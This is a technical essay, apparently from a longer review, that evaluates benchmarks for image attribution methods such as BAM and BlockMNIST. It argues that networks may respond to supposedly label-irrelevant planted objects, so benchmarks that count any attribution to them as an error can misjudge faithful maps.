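That condition concerns the trained networks, so Yang and Kim tested it by removing parts of the images. To remove an object, they used the original scene photograph. To remove a scene, they filled everything outside the object with grey. Yang and Kim report these accuracies in the July version:

| Network | Object and scene | Only the part it was trained to name | Only the other part |
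|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 93.6% | 9.8% |

Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so the scene network can't identify the scene from the object alone. It is nearly as accurate without the object as with it. About 98% of each network's correct predictions stayed correct when the irrelevant part of the image was removed.

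They also compared each network's outputs before and after the removal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The outputs barely changed for images that the network classified correctly both times, with a median divergence of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ for either network. For images on which one of the two answers was wrong, the median was 1.0 for the scene network and 2.2 for the object network. The near-zero median therefore excludes the images where the object made the most difference.

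The second comparison needs stronger evidence, because it is meant to show that the object matters less than the scenery under it. In the July figures, accuracy was slightly lower without objects, at 93.6% against 94.0%. In the November version, Yang and Kim report that the scene network was more accurate without the objects, and that its confidence rose in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly and stayed roughly the same in the rest. This supports the claim about relative importance, since uncovering the scenery helped more than losing the object hurt. It doesn't show that the object had no effect on the scene network, because removing the object also uncovers the scenery.

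### Ten networks and one dog

Yang and Kim also wanted cases where the planted object was somewhere between deciding the label and being irrelevant to it. They made ten more training sets of 10,000 scene-labeled images each, with dogs as the only planted objects. In the first set, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. In the second, dogs appeared in every image of two classes, and so on up to the tenth, where they appeared in every image. They call the share of classes with dogs the dog's commonality, *k*, which runs from 0.1 to 1. They trained one scene network on each set.

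A dog is stronger evidence for "bamboo forest" when fewer classes contain one. At *k* = 0.1, seeing a dog raises the probability of bamboo forest from 10% to 100%. At *k* = 0.2 it rises only to 50%, and at *k* = 1 it stays at 10%. Yang and Kim therefore expected the networks to rely less on the dog as *k* increased.

To check this, they took the dog out of the bamboo forests at test time. For the network with *k* = 0.1, accuracy on that class fell from 97% to 78%. So the network had learned enough about bamboo to recognise most of the forests without a dog, even though it could have identified every one by its dog. With dogs in two classes, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 98% to 77%. Over the whole range of *k*, the drop generally became smaller as *k* increased.

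The accuracy drops are needed to establish the order of importance among the ten networks, because the expected order doesn't follow from the training sets alone. In the nine sets where some classes had no dog, a picture without a dog was never a bamboo forest. A network could have learned to use the dog's absence as evidence against bamboo forest, and that evidence is equally strong at *k* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.9.

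### From a map to a number

All three of BAM's scores start from the average attribution inside a region. For a network *f* and an image *x*, this is

*g*(*f*, *x*) = Σₚ *e*ₚ*m*ₚ / Σₚ *m*ₚ

where *e*ₚ is the attribution of pixel *p*, rescaled so that the map runs from 0 to 1, and *m*ₚ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. If an object covered four pixels with attributions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, its average would be 0.6. Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions, because they are looking for features that a method wrongly marks as important. They also use only images that the network classifies correctly, so that a method doesn't lose points for the network's mistakes.

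**Model contrast score.** The first score compares two networks on the same images. Let *G*(*f*) be the average of *g*(*f*, *x*) over the images, with the object as the region. Then

MCS = *G*(*f*₁) − *G*(*f*₂)

where the object matters more to *f*₁ than to *f*₂. In the main test, *f*₁ is the object network and *f*₂ is the scene network. Suppose that a method gives the objects in three images averages of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the object network, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the scene network. The overall averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so the score is 0.4. A method whose averages were 0.6 and 0.55 would score only 0.05, since its maps hardly change when the task changes.

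Yang and Kim subtract because a low value for the scene network does not by itself show that a method is good. A method that gave every pixel zero would have the lowest possible value, but its contrast would also be zero. Methods may also use different scales, so 0.3 could mean "important" for one and "unimportant" for another.

For the ten dog networks, *f*₁ is each network in turn and *f*₂ is the one trained with dogs in every class. The resulting contrasts should decrease along with the accuracy drops. According to PyPI, the released package makes this comparison with 200 pictures of dogs in bedrooms, although the paper measured the accuracy drops on bamboo forests.

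**Input dependence rate.** The second score uses the scene network alone. For each of *N* scenes, let *x*ᵢ⁺ be the image with the object and *x*ᵢ⁻ the image without it. The region is the same in both, namely the pixels that the object covers or would cover. The score is the share of pairs in which the object gets less attribution than the scenery:

IDR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*g*(*f*, *x*ᵢ⁺) < *g*(*f*, *x*ᵢ⁻)]

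The bold **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, a method might produce these averages for four scenes:

| Scene | Region with the object | Same region without it | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 0.20 | 0.35 | yes |
| Corn field | 0.40 | 0.30 | no |
| Bamboo forest | 0.10 | 0.25 | yes |
| Another bedroom | 0.30 | 0.32 | yes |

The rate is 75%, and Yang and Kim treat the remaining 25% as the rate of false positives. When randomly chosen regions replace the object's outline, the rate is around 50%.

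**Input independence rate.** The third score needs no specially trained pair of networks. It starts from the idea that if a change to an image leaves the network's output alone, it should also leave the explanation alone. To find such a change, Yang and Kim take a network trained on scenes without any pasted objects and compute a patch δ for each image *x* by minimising

‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)‖² − η‖δ‖² + *R*

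Here *f*(*x*) is the full list of class scores. The first term keeps the scores close to their original values. The second, with weight η = 0.01, rewards a large patch, because otherwise the best solution would be to change nothing. The term *R* penalises pixel values outside the valid range and changes outside the patch's area. The optimisation starts with the picture of a dog and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent. Yang and Kim limit how much the pixels can change, so the result still looks like a dog. In one example, the first term ended at 0.2, while the same measure of the original scores was 31.9.

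Such patches exist because a patch has thousands of pixels but the network outputs only ten class scores, so the pixels can change in many ways without changing the scores. Yang and Kim report that they could find such a patch for any image.

They then compare the region's average attribution with and without the patch:

IIR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[|*g*(*f*, *x*ᵢ + δᵢ) − *g*(*f*, *x*ᵢ)| / *g*(*f*, *x*ᵢ) < *t*]

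The threshold *t* is 10%, which they chose by eye as the point where a difference in the maps becomes visible. If the average goes from 0.40 to 0.43 in one image, a change of 7.5%, the image counts as correct. If it goes from 0.20 to 0.25 in another, a change of 25%, the image counts as a false positive. With just these two images, the rate would be 50%.

The expected attribution for a dog differs between the two rates. Every image used to train the scene network contained an object, so Yang and Kim expect the network to have become less sensitive to objects, and the dog's attribution should be low. The network in the patch test was trained on scenes without pasted dogs. It may be highly sensitive to that part of the image, and the attribution there only has to stay the same.

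### How the methods scored

Yang and Kim tested Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, and some combinations of them. They tested TCAV only with the contrast score, because the two rates require an explanation of each image.

Over 10,000 images, TCAV had the highest contrast between the object and scene networks, followed closely by Grad-CAM and then by SmoothGrad, which did better than the plain gradient. Changing the size and position of the objects made little difference to these scores.

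The ten dog networks gave a similar ranking. As dogs appeared in more classes, the attributions from TCAV and Grad-CAM fell roughly in step with the measured accuracy drops, with TCAV correlating most strongly. The other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the dog's outline stayed visible in its maps whether dogs appeared in one class or all ten. Adebayo and colleagues had seen the same behaviour when they replaced a network's weights with random ones. The dog networks are a more demanding comparison because all ten had learned to classify scenes and differed mainly in how useful the dog had been during training.

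Grad-CAM and the plain gradient produced the fewest false positives as measured by the input dependence rate. Yang and Kim point out that the plain gradient also requires the least computation of these methods, and that several of the others compute it first and then process it further.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient also did best on the input independence rate. In over 80% of the images, most of the other methods gave the region much more attribution once it contained the dog patch, although the patch had almost no effect on the class scores. The dog stood out in the maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

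A function of two inputs shows why multiplying by the input has this effect. Let the score be *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is 1 for the input (1, 0). Adding 5 to both values gives (6, 5) and leaves the score at 1, because the two changes cancel. The gradient is (1, −1) in both cases, but gradient times input goes from (1, 0) to (6, −5). These two attributions still sum to 1, but BAM keeps only the positive one. Yang and Kim conclude that their result "calls into question" the common practice of multiplying attributions by the image before displaying them.

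The plain gradient did well on both rates but had a low contrast score, because the dependence rate reflects only which of two values is larger, while the contrast score measures the size of a difference. If a method always gave the object 0.20 and the scenery 0.21, its dependence rate would be perfect, but a reader could not see the difference in its maps. Yang and Kim therefore recommend choosing a method by the score that matters for the task. Someone who needs few false positives could use Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, but someone comparing two networks would have reason to avoid the plain gradient.

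### What Yang and Kim claim for the benchmark

Yang and Kim present BAM as an alternative to deletion tests. It doesn't assume that an image has one unique set of important pixels, which helps when either of two features would be enough for the prediction. It also explains the original network, whereas ROAR trains a new one. ROAR needs more computation for each additional method under test, while BAM needs a fixed set of networks that anyone can reuse. Yang and Kim add that BAM's inputs resemble the training data. This is true of the images with objects, but the scene network's BAM training included no object-free images, and the dependence rate uses an object-free image in every pair.

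"Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance" also lists several limits. All three scores test for false positives, so a method could miss important features without losing points. The 10% threshold depends on what people can see, and should change with the application. The paper doesn't present the scores as a complete set or as a replacement for studies with human users. It describes BAM as a check that takes few resources and can reject a poor method before such studies.

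Some of the images look unnatural, such as one of a large dog floating in a corn field. In the July version, Yang and Kim reply that this doesn't harm their findings, because the pasted pixels serve only to identify a region of the image. Their argument works for comparisons within the dataset, but it doesn't establish whether the rankings would hold for ordinary photographs.

Yang and Kim say that a method that scores well on BAM is not guaranteed to give correct attributions for real images. They argue that the benchmark is still useful because a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones, which would make a low score more informative than a high one.

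The argument is plausible when the harder task requires the same ability under worse conditions. If a method can't separate a dog with a sharp outline from the scenery around it, we have little reason to expect it to separate a bird from the foliage behind it. But Yang and Kim didn't test any method on both kinds of image with a known answer, so they have no direct evidence that failures carry over. Failures don't always carry over between tests. Guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation check but later passed Yona and Greenfeld's version of it on different images.

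## Can a network learn an object that carries no information about the label?

BAM's dependence rate relies on the expectation that a network trained to name scenes will come to rely little on objects that appear equally often in all of them. Yang and Kim expect the gradient for such objects to become small, which allows for some response. Most benchmarks of this kind don't allow for any. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen image benchmarks, twelve of which use a yes-or-no mask as the reference explanation. Pixels outside the mask count as unimportant, so any attribution there counts as an error.

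There is a good argument for this. Suppose an experimenter chooses an object and its position without looking at the scene or the label. For anyone who can see the rest of the picture, the object then adds nothing:

P(label | visible scene, object) = P(label | visible scene)

For example, suppose the visible scene makes "bedroom" 70% likely, and a dog appears in 10% of bedrooms and 10% of other scenes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bedroom given both the scene and the dog is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1), which is still 70%. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest on average when the network outputs these probabilities. A network that changed its prediction when the dog appeared would therefore have a higher average loss than one that kept it at 70%.

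So the best possible classifier, trained perfectly on unlimited data, ignores the dog in images like the training images. But a real network learns from a finite dataset, starts from particular weights, and gives an output for every possible image, including images nobody would ever show it. An object with no information about the label can affect its output in several ways.

### A constant patch can act as an offset

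The simplest case is a patch that looks the same in every training image. Take a logistic model, which computes a score and turns it into a probability. Besides its terms for the scenery, it has an offset *b* and a weight *w* on one patch pixel *u*:

score = scenery terms + *b* + *wu*

Suppose that *u* equals 1 in every image, and that fitting the data requires a total offset of −2, which gives an image with no other evidence a probability of 12%. Any *b* and *w* that add up to −2 then fit equally well, including *b* = −2 and *w* = 0, which ignores the patch. At each step, gradient descent changes *b* in proportion to the model's error, and *w* in proportion to the error times *u*. Since *u* is 1, the two changes are identical. If both parameters start at zero, they stay equal and end at −1 each, so gradient descent doesn't find the solution that ignores the patch.

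The pixel carries no information about the label, yet its weight is −1. Setting the pixel to 0 would raise the score by 1 and the probability from 12% to 27%, so a gradient map that marks it correctly describes the model. Test accuracy can't reveal this dependence, because the model has the same outputs as the ideal one on every image that contains the patch. A penalty on the squared weights wouldn't remove the dependence either if it also covers the offset, since the penalty is (−1)² + (−1)² = 2 for this model and (−2)² + 0² = 4 for the ideal one.

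A larger patch supplies a larger share of the offset. Each patch weight ends up equal to *b* times its pixel value, so the whole patch contributes *b* times the sum of the squared values. A 10-by-10-pixel colour patch has 300 values. If each is a random number between 0 and 1, their squares add up to about 100, and the patch supplies about 99% of the offset.

### Changes that training never showed

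A weight changes in proportion to the value of its input, so a weight on a pixel that is always 0 keeps its random starting value. Similarly, in a network whose first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, training can change the weights on a coloured patch only in proportion to the patch's own pattern, which is one direction out of 300. The weights keep their starting values in the other 299 directions, so changing the patch in one of those directions will alter the output in a way that no training example shaped.

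Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the effect can be large. They studied networks with *d* inputs and *m* hidden units, in which only the first layer is trained, and data that never vary in ℓ of the *d* directions. If *k* hidden units are active for a given input, then with high probability the length of the gradient in the unvaried directions is at least

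√(*k*ℓ / 2*md*)

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, *d* is 3,072. With 299 unvaried directions and half the units active, the bound is about 0.16, and it doesn't shrink with further training. Melamed and colleagues also show that when there are many more unvaried directions than hidden units, a small change in those directions can flip the predicted class, and the same change works for many inputs.

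Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the problem. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) considers adding noise in directions where the data don't vary as another remedy. With enough data, this noise shrinks the untrained weights, but it does so slowly in linear networks and can make the trained network less accurate.

Convolutional networks are less exposed to this because they apply the same filters across the whole image, so the rest of the image trains the filters that process the patch. But many of these networks have a later layer with separate weights for each location, where a constant patch can again act as an offset or leave weights untrained.

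### Chance links in a finite dataset

Even if the process that generates the images chooses objects independently of the label, any finite set of images will depart slightly from independence. Suppose the labels are ten equally common scenes, and a particular cut-out of a dog appears in three training images. The probability that all three show the same scene is 1 in 100. In a dataset with 10,000 such cut-outs, about 100 would predict the scene perfectly during training. BAM has the same number of dogs in every scene, but this doesn't balance individual dogs or colours of dog across scenes.

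Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, tested whether networks learn such accidental links. They put a frame of random noise around images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The noise was unrelated to the label. After training, they blanked out the pictures in the training images and gave the network only the frames. It predicted the labels of the missing pictures more accurately than chance, which was possible only if it had memorised something about the frames. This happened with fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets. With more training images, accuracy on new pictures rose and accuracy on the frames alone fell.

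Their theory explains why the two are connected. It covers models whose output is linear in the trainable weights and that fit the training data exactly. Let *f* be the trained model and *f*₋ the same model trained without one particular image, whose label is *g*. If someone keeps that image's frame but puts an unrelated picture inside it, then approximately

*f*(frame, new picture) = *f*₋(frame, new picture) + γ[*g* − *f*₋(frame, old picture)]

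The expression in square brackets is the error the model would have made on the image without training on it. Training corrects this error, and the frame reproduces a share γ of the correction whenever it appears again. If the label is 1, a model trained without the image would have output 0.4, and γ is 0.25, then the frame alone adds 0.15 to the output. A model that generalises well would have made only a small error, so it has little to memorise.

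Bombari and Mondelli prove that γ is above zero for two standard simplified models of a neural network. In one of them, γ depends on α, the share of the input that the frame occupies, and on the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. For two of the activation functions they tested, the formula gives γ = α² and γ = α⁸. If the frame takes up half the input, γ is 0.25 for the first and 0.004 for the second, so two networks trained on the same images could differ greatly in how much they memorise.

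The experiment shows that frames can influence the output, but it doesn't measure how much they influence it when the picture is visible. A new frame would have no memorised label. The weights that store the links between old frames and labels might still respond to it, but the response would be unrelated to the new picture's label.

### Features from earlier training, and hidden scenery

The BAM networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds. The scene network therefore began with units that respond strongly to dogs. It could ignore dogs only if it learned, during training on scenes, to reduce that response or cancel it in a later layer.

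An object also covers part of the scene. Suppose an image has ten patches, each of which is yellow with probability 0.8 in a corn field and 0.2 in a bedroom, and the two scenes are equally common. A grey backpack covers four patches, and three of the six visible ones are yellow. Each yellow patch multiplies the odds of a corn field by 4, and each patch of another colour divides them by 4, so the odds are even. A network that treated the backpack as four grey patches of scenery would put the odds of a corn field at 1 to 256.

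The best classifier therefore has to detect the backpack to exclude its pixels. Much like a suppressor variable, the backpack improves the prediction by correcting how the network interprets other pixels. It makes no difference which object covers the scene, so replacing the backpack with a suitcase of the same shape wouldn't change the best classifier's output, but repainting the backpack to look like corn would. The equation at the start of this section is still true, but its "visible scene" includes information about which pixels belong to the scene, which a network has to work out from the image.

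### What changes when the object varies

When the object varies at random, training pushes the network toward ignoring it. In the logistic model, suppose *u* is now 0 in half of the images and 2 in the other half, regardless of the label, so its average is still 1. With *b* = *w* = −1, the total offset would be −1 in half of the images and −3 in the rest, but the offset that fits the data is −2 in all of them. The best solution is now *b* = −2 and *w* = 0.

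This pressure is easiest to calculate for squared error. If an object feature has variance σ², is independent of everything else and has weight *w*, it adds *w*²σ² to the average error. Gradient descent shrinks the weight towards zero at a rate proportional to *w*σ². The more a feature varies, the faster its weight shrinks, so a feature that barely varies can keep a nonzero weight for a long time.

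Variation closes some of the ways in which an object can affect the output, but not all:

| How the object affects the output | Same patch in every image | Object that varies at random |
|---|---|---|
| As an offset | Possible | Not through its appearance, but possible through the presence of some object |
| Through changes absent from training | Possible | Only for changes unlike those between the training objects |
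| Through chance links with the label | Impossible, because a constant can't correlate with anything | Possible, but weaker with more data |
| Through features from earlier training | Possible, as an offset | Possible, but training works against it |
| By hiding scenery | The same pixels are always missing, so the network needn't detect the patch | Possible |

The first row matters for BAM because every image used to train the scene network contained an object, although the objects varied. The network's offset could therefore have included the effect of an object being present. An image with no object would then get a different score even if the network did not distinguish dogs from backpacks.

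Training also does less to suppress a network's response to a varying object once the network is confident. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 10 higher than the other. If an object randomly raises or lowers this lead by 1, the average cross-entropy rises by only about 0.00002. If the scores were level, the same effect would raise it by 0.12, nearly 5,000 times as much. An accurate network can therefore keep a noticeable response to an object with almost no increase in loss.

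Cross-entropy also depends only on the differences between class scores. If a dog raised all ten scores by 5, the softmax probabilities would not change, so the loss would not penalize the effect. A faithful map of any one class score would still mark the dog.

### A random patch in CIFAR-10

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment similar to the constant-patch example. (The first author is Beomsu Kim, not Been Kim, who worked on BAM and TCAV.) Kim and colleagues wanted to know why gradient maps are often speckled with bright pixels that seem unrelated to the object. They set out to refute one hypothesis in the field, that these pixels are crucial to the network's decision.

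Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10-pixel patch of random colours. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 74.6% when trained on the original images. The gradient inside the patch was consistently nonzero across the test images. Kim and colleagues concluded that gradient maps can be "untruthful", because the patch is irrelevant to the task.

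This doesn't follow. The patch is irrelevant to the label, but the maps describe how the network's score responds to it. A nonzero gradient inside the patch means that changing the patch slightly changes the score. The maps therefore correctly showed that the network's function depended on the patch, at least for small changes. The constant-patch example shows how such a dependence can arise without affecting accuracy.

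The result might still count against the claim that bright pixels are *crucial*, since a score can respond to a pixel without depending on it much. Settling that would require replacing the patch with other patches and comparing the change in the scores with the change caused by altering other parts of the image. Kim and colleagues report no such test. The two accuracies can't replace it, because they belong to two different networks.

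Their explanation for the noise also fits poorly with calling the maps untruthful. They argue that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, so the values these features produce pass from layer to layer. To support this, they blanked out the network's internal responses to either the object or the background in 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The correct class's lead fell more when they blanked out the object. But if information from the background or the patch does reach the output, a map that marks it reflects something the network does.

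This matters because Kim and colleagues also used the patch to rank attribution methods. They summed the absolute attribution inside the patch and wrote that a reasonable method should give a total near zero. A version of their own method, RectGrad, had the lowest total. RectGrad follows the gradient back through the network but drops units whose contribution is below a threshold. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline image, also did well. If the network used the patch as part of its offset, methods with low totals missed a real influence and ranked higher partly because of that mistake.

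### A digit and a null block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset that allows a more careful check. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square with lines through it, whatever the label. The digit is at the top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

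They trained a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network, and both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. The gradient maps of both networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit, although by the usual reasoning a correct map should be bright on the digit and dark on the null block.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradient marks where a digit could have been as well as where it is, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. Their gradient maps highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, so these networks had learned almost nothing about digits in that position.

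The control's null block has the same kind of pattern in the same place in every image, much like the patch in CIFAR-10, yet the gradient there was faint. A constant patch can become part of the offset or leave weights untrained, but in these networks the effect was small compared with the response to the digit. The paper's standard training recipe penalizes large weights, which may have helped keep the effect small. Shah and colleagues also looked for traces of the starting weights in networks trained on four ordinary image datasets. The gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them, so leftover starting weights probably don't explain noisy maps on ordinary images.

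### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task. Each input has *d* blocks. One block in the first half contains a signal, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. All other blocks, including the whole second half, contain faint noise.

With ten blocks of one number each and no noise, an input from the positive class could be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The sum of the first five numbers always gives the right label. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five blocks and 0 for the other five, no matter which block contains the signal.

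The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and unlimited hidden units. A result by Chizat and Bach implies that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which has the largest possible lead on its hardest example for a given total size of weights. Shah and colleagues show that one such classifier has the same weight on every block that can contain the signal. The main step of the proof is to replace a hidden unit's unequal weights on two of these blocks with their average. This doesn't increase the total size of the weights, and the classifier does at least as well as before. Repeating the step makes the weights on all these blocks equal.

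In that classifier, the gradient has the same size on every block that could contain the signal and is exactly zero on all other blocks. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and other max-margin classifiers might behave differently. But when Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number example, they found equal gradients on the first five inputs.

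The theorem partly supports the assumption behind planted-object benchmarks. The classifier completely ignores the noise in the second half, which varies at random and carries no information about the label. The assumption fails for the first half, where an uninformative block sits in a place that is informative in other images. BAM's networks are in the same situation, because its objects can cover any part of the scene and evidence about the scene can appear in any of those places. A gradient inside the dog's outline may show that the score would rise if those pixels looked more like bedroom furniture.

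### Is leakage an error?

In the ten-number example, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity. If any of the four empty blocks in the first half changed from 0 to 1, the score would rise by 1. But none of those blocks contributes to the current score, because they are all zero. Gradient times input gives 1 for the signal and 0 everywhere else.

Shah and colleagues describe leakage as natural in hindsight, since the gradient reflects how the output would change if digit-like strokes appeared in the null block. They object that people are likely to read the map as showing which parts of this image mattered, and so conclude that the square pattern mattered.

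Multiplying by the input doesn't solve the problem in real networks, because the null block isn't blank. Shah and colleagues tested integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. All five highlighted the null block as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the methods highlighted only the digit, except that layer-wise relevance propagation also highlighted the null block in the ResNet-18.

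The occlusion result raises a doubt about the check that Shah and colleagues used. The occlusion map could be bright on the null block only if covering part of that block changed the score. This is compatible with the unchanged predictions. A network with 99.99% accuracy probably gives the predicted class a large lead on most images, so its score can move a good deal before the prediction changes. The change in score may have been small, since a map shows only relative values. It may also have come from the edges of the covering patch, which could look like strokes of a digit. But the reference explanation requires that the network not use the block at all, and unchanged predictions don't establish that.

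### Networks trained to resist small changes

Leakage largely disappeared in adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training alters each training image, within a fixed limit, to increase the network's loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. These networks were as accurate as the standard ones on BlockMNIST, and their gradient maps highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The five other methods gave similar results, again except for layer-wise relevance propagation.

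The ten-number example suggests why. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35, the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …) can become (−0.35, −0.35, 0.65, −0.35, −0.35, …). The first five numbers now add up to −0.75, so a network that uses their sum gives the wrong answer.

A safer network has a separate detector for each position, with a threshold. Let each detector add 3*x* − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and let a matching detector subtract in the same way for negative values. On the original input, the signal contributes 2. The detectors at the empty positions are below their thresholds, so they contribute nothing and the gradient there is zero. After the attack, the signal contributes 0.95 and each of the four other positions subtracts 0.05, which leaves 0.75 and the right answer. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to detectors of this form. They couldn't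 prove it, but the weights of networks they trained were consistent with it.

Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast on ordinary images. They ranked pixels by gradient, then trained new networks on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels led to better accuracy when fewer than about 40% of each image's pixels remained. For adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels led to better accuracy. As with ROAR, the new networks may use different features from the original ones, which Shah and colleagues list as a limitation.

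The same attribution method can therefore highlight an uninformative block or leave it dark in the same images, depending on how the network was trained. A mask drawn from the dataset is the same for both networks. Judged against that mask, the gradient method would fail on one network and pass on the other, although it gives the exact derivative of the score for both.

### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

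Researchers still use the assumption in its strong form. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested methods related to Grad-CAM on a new synthetic dataset. Each image shows one of six shapes (a filled or empty circle, square or triangle) on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position are random. All six classes use the same set of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds differ from the training backgrounds. The networks reached about 99% accuracy.

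Domeniconi and colleagues take the shape's mask as the reference explanation. They write that the background doesn't predict the class, so including it in an attribution "is definitely an error". This calls for caution because, as they write in their introduction, an attribution map should reflect what the model does and not what a user expects, and in real datasets the correct map depends on the model. They argue that the balanced backgrounds and high accuracy make it reasonable to assume that their networks rely on the shapes.

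The backgrounds vary, so they can't act as a fixed offset, and a network can't reach 99% accuracy on new backgrounds by memorising old ones. But these drawings are full of round heads, striped shirts and triangular roofs. A network that detects circles anywhere in the image will probably respond to a round hat, just as the BlockMNIST networks responded to places where a digit could have been. If the hat raises the score for "filled circle" a little, a faithful map of that score should mark the hat a little. An accuracy of 99% shows that such shapes rarely change the predicted class, but they could still change the score.

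A little background attribution can greatly lower a method's score. Domeniconi and colleagues score each map by its cosine similarity with the mask, which is 1 for a perfect match. For example, a shape might cover 100 pixels of a 100 by 100 image, and a map might give each of those pixels a value of 1. If the map is zero elsewhere, the similarity is 1. If it gives every background pixel 0.1, the similarity falls to 0.71, and at 0.2 it falls to 0.45. If the networks do respond weakly to the whole background, a map that shows this response gets a lower score for it.

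Domeniconi and colleagues used the same mask to judge other evaluation measures. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and asked which measures that need no reference explanation agreed best with the mask. The best was ARCC, their own combination of a deletion test, a measure of the map's stability and a penalty for highlighting much of the image. This penalty favours maps that resemble a small mask. On a second dataset, whose reference scores come from removing parts of a bird and measuring the network's response, ARCC did about as well as the deletion test alone.

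### Changing the object and measuring the score

An experimenter can directly measure whether a particular network uses a particular object by changing the object, keeping the rest of the scene fixed, and recording how much the output changes.

The replacement should have the same outline as the original object, because otherwise the change also hides or uncovers scenery. It should come from the same collection as the training objects, so that the network has seen images of that kind. The experimenter should record the class score that the attribution map explains, since accuracy and probabilities can barely change when the score changes a lot. For example, if a network has two classes and the correct one leads by 16, reducing that lead by 1 lowers the probability of the correct class by only about 0.0000002.

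A change in the score also needs something to compare it with. The experimenter could keep the object and replace an equal area of scenery with scenery from other images. Suppose that both networks below give a bedroom a score of 14.0 with the original dog:

| Network | Score with three other objects in the dog's outline | Score with three other pieces of scenery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14.0, 14.1, 13.9 | 11.2, 15.8, 9.7 |
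| B | 12.1, 15.6, 13.0 | 11.5, 15.9, 10.2 |

Network A hardly responds to which object is there. If an occlusion-style method also fills the dog's outline with other objects, and it attributes more to the dog than to the scenery, we can fairly call the result a false positive. Network B may be just as accurate as A, but it responds to the object more than half as much as to the scenery. A benchmark that counted any attribution to the dog as an error would therefore be wrong about B.

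The change also has to match what the attribution method measures. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so the experimenter should test it by changing the pixels slightly and checking the slope. Swapping whole objects doesn't test a gradient, which may reflect scenery that could have been in the dog's place. BlockMNIST would need both tests, one that replaces the null pattern with other patterns and one that adds faint strokes of a digit to the null pattern.

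For the CIFAR-10 patch, the test would only require running the network on the test images a few times, with a different colour in the corner each time. The nonzero gradients already imply that the class scores would change, and the test would show by how much. If the change is about a hundredth of the effect of changing the object in the photograph, a map that highlights the patch is misleading. If the two effects are comparable, the network has learned to use a patch that carried no information about the label.

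## What do the scores on pasted-object images fail to test?

Yang and Kim made some of the measurements that such a check requires by removing the pasted objects from BAM's images and recording how the networks' accuracy and confidence changed. Their figures support some of BAM's comparisons, but also suggest that in some cases its scores would penalise a correct map or reward a wrong one.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that BAM's design lets a network use features other than the intended ones, and that its removal tests rely on unfamiliar images. Further weaknesses follow from simple calculations using BAM's formulas and published figures, but these are inferences, not findings of either team.

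### What the removal figures show

The scene network classified the scene correctly in 9.8% of images that showed only the object on a grey background. Zhou and colleagues argue that the network was not trained on such images, so it may have failed because it behaves erratically on them, not because it ignores objects.

The result was also bound to be close to 10% whatever the network had learned about objects, because BAM pairs every object equally often with every scene. A network that answered "bedroom" for every dog and "corn field" for every backpack would be responding strongly to objects, yet it would still be right about 10% of the time.

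By the same reasoning, the object network must be using the objects, because it names them with 91.1% accuracy and they can't be identified from the scene.

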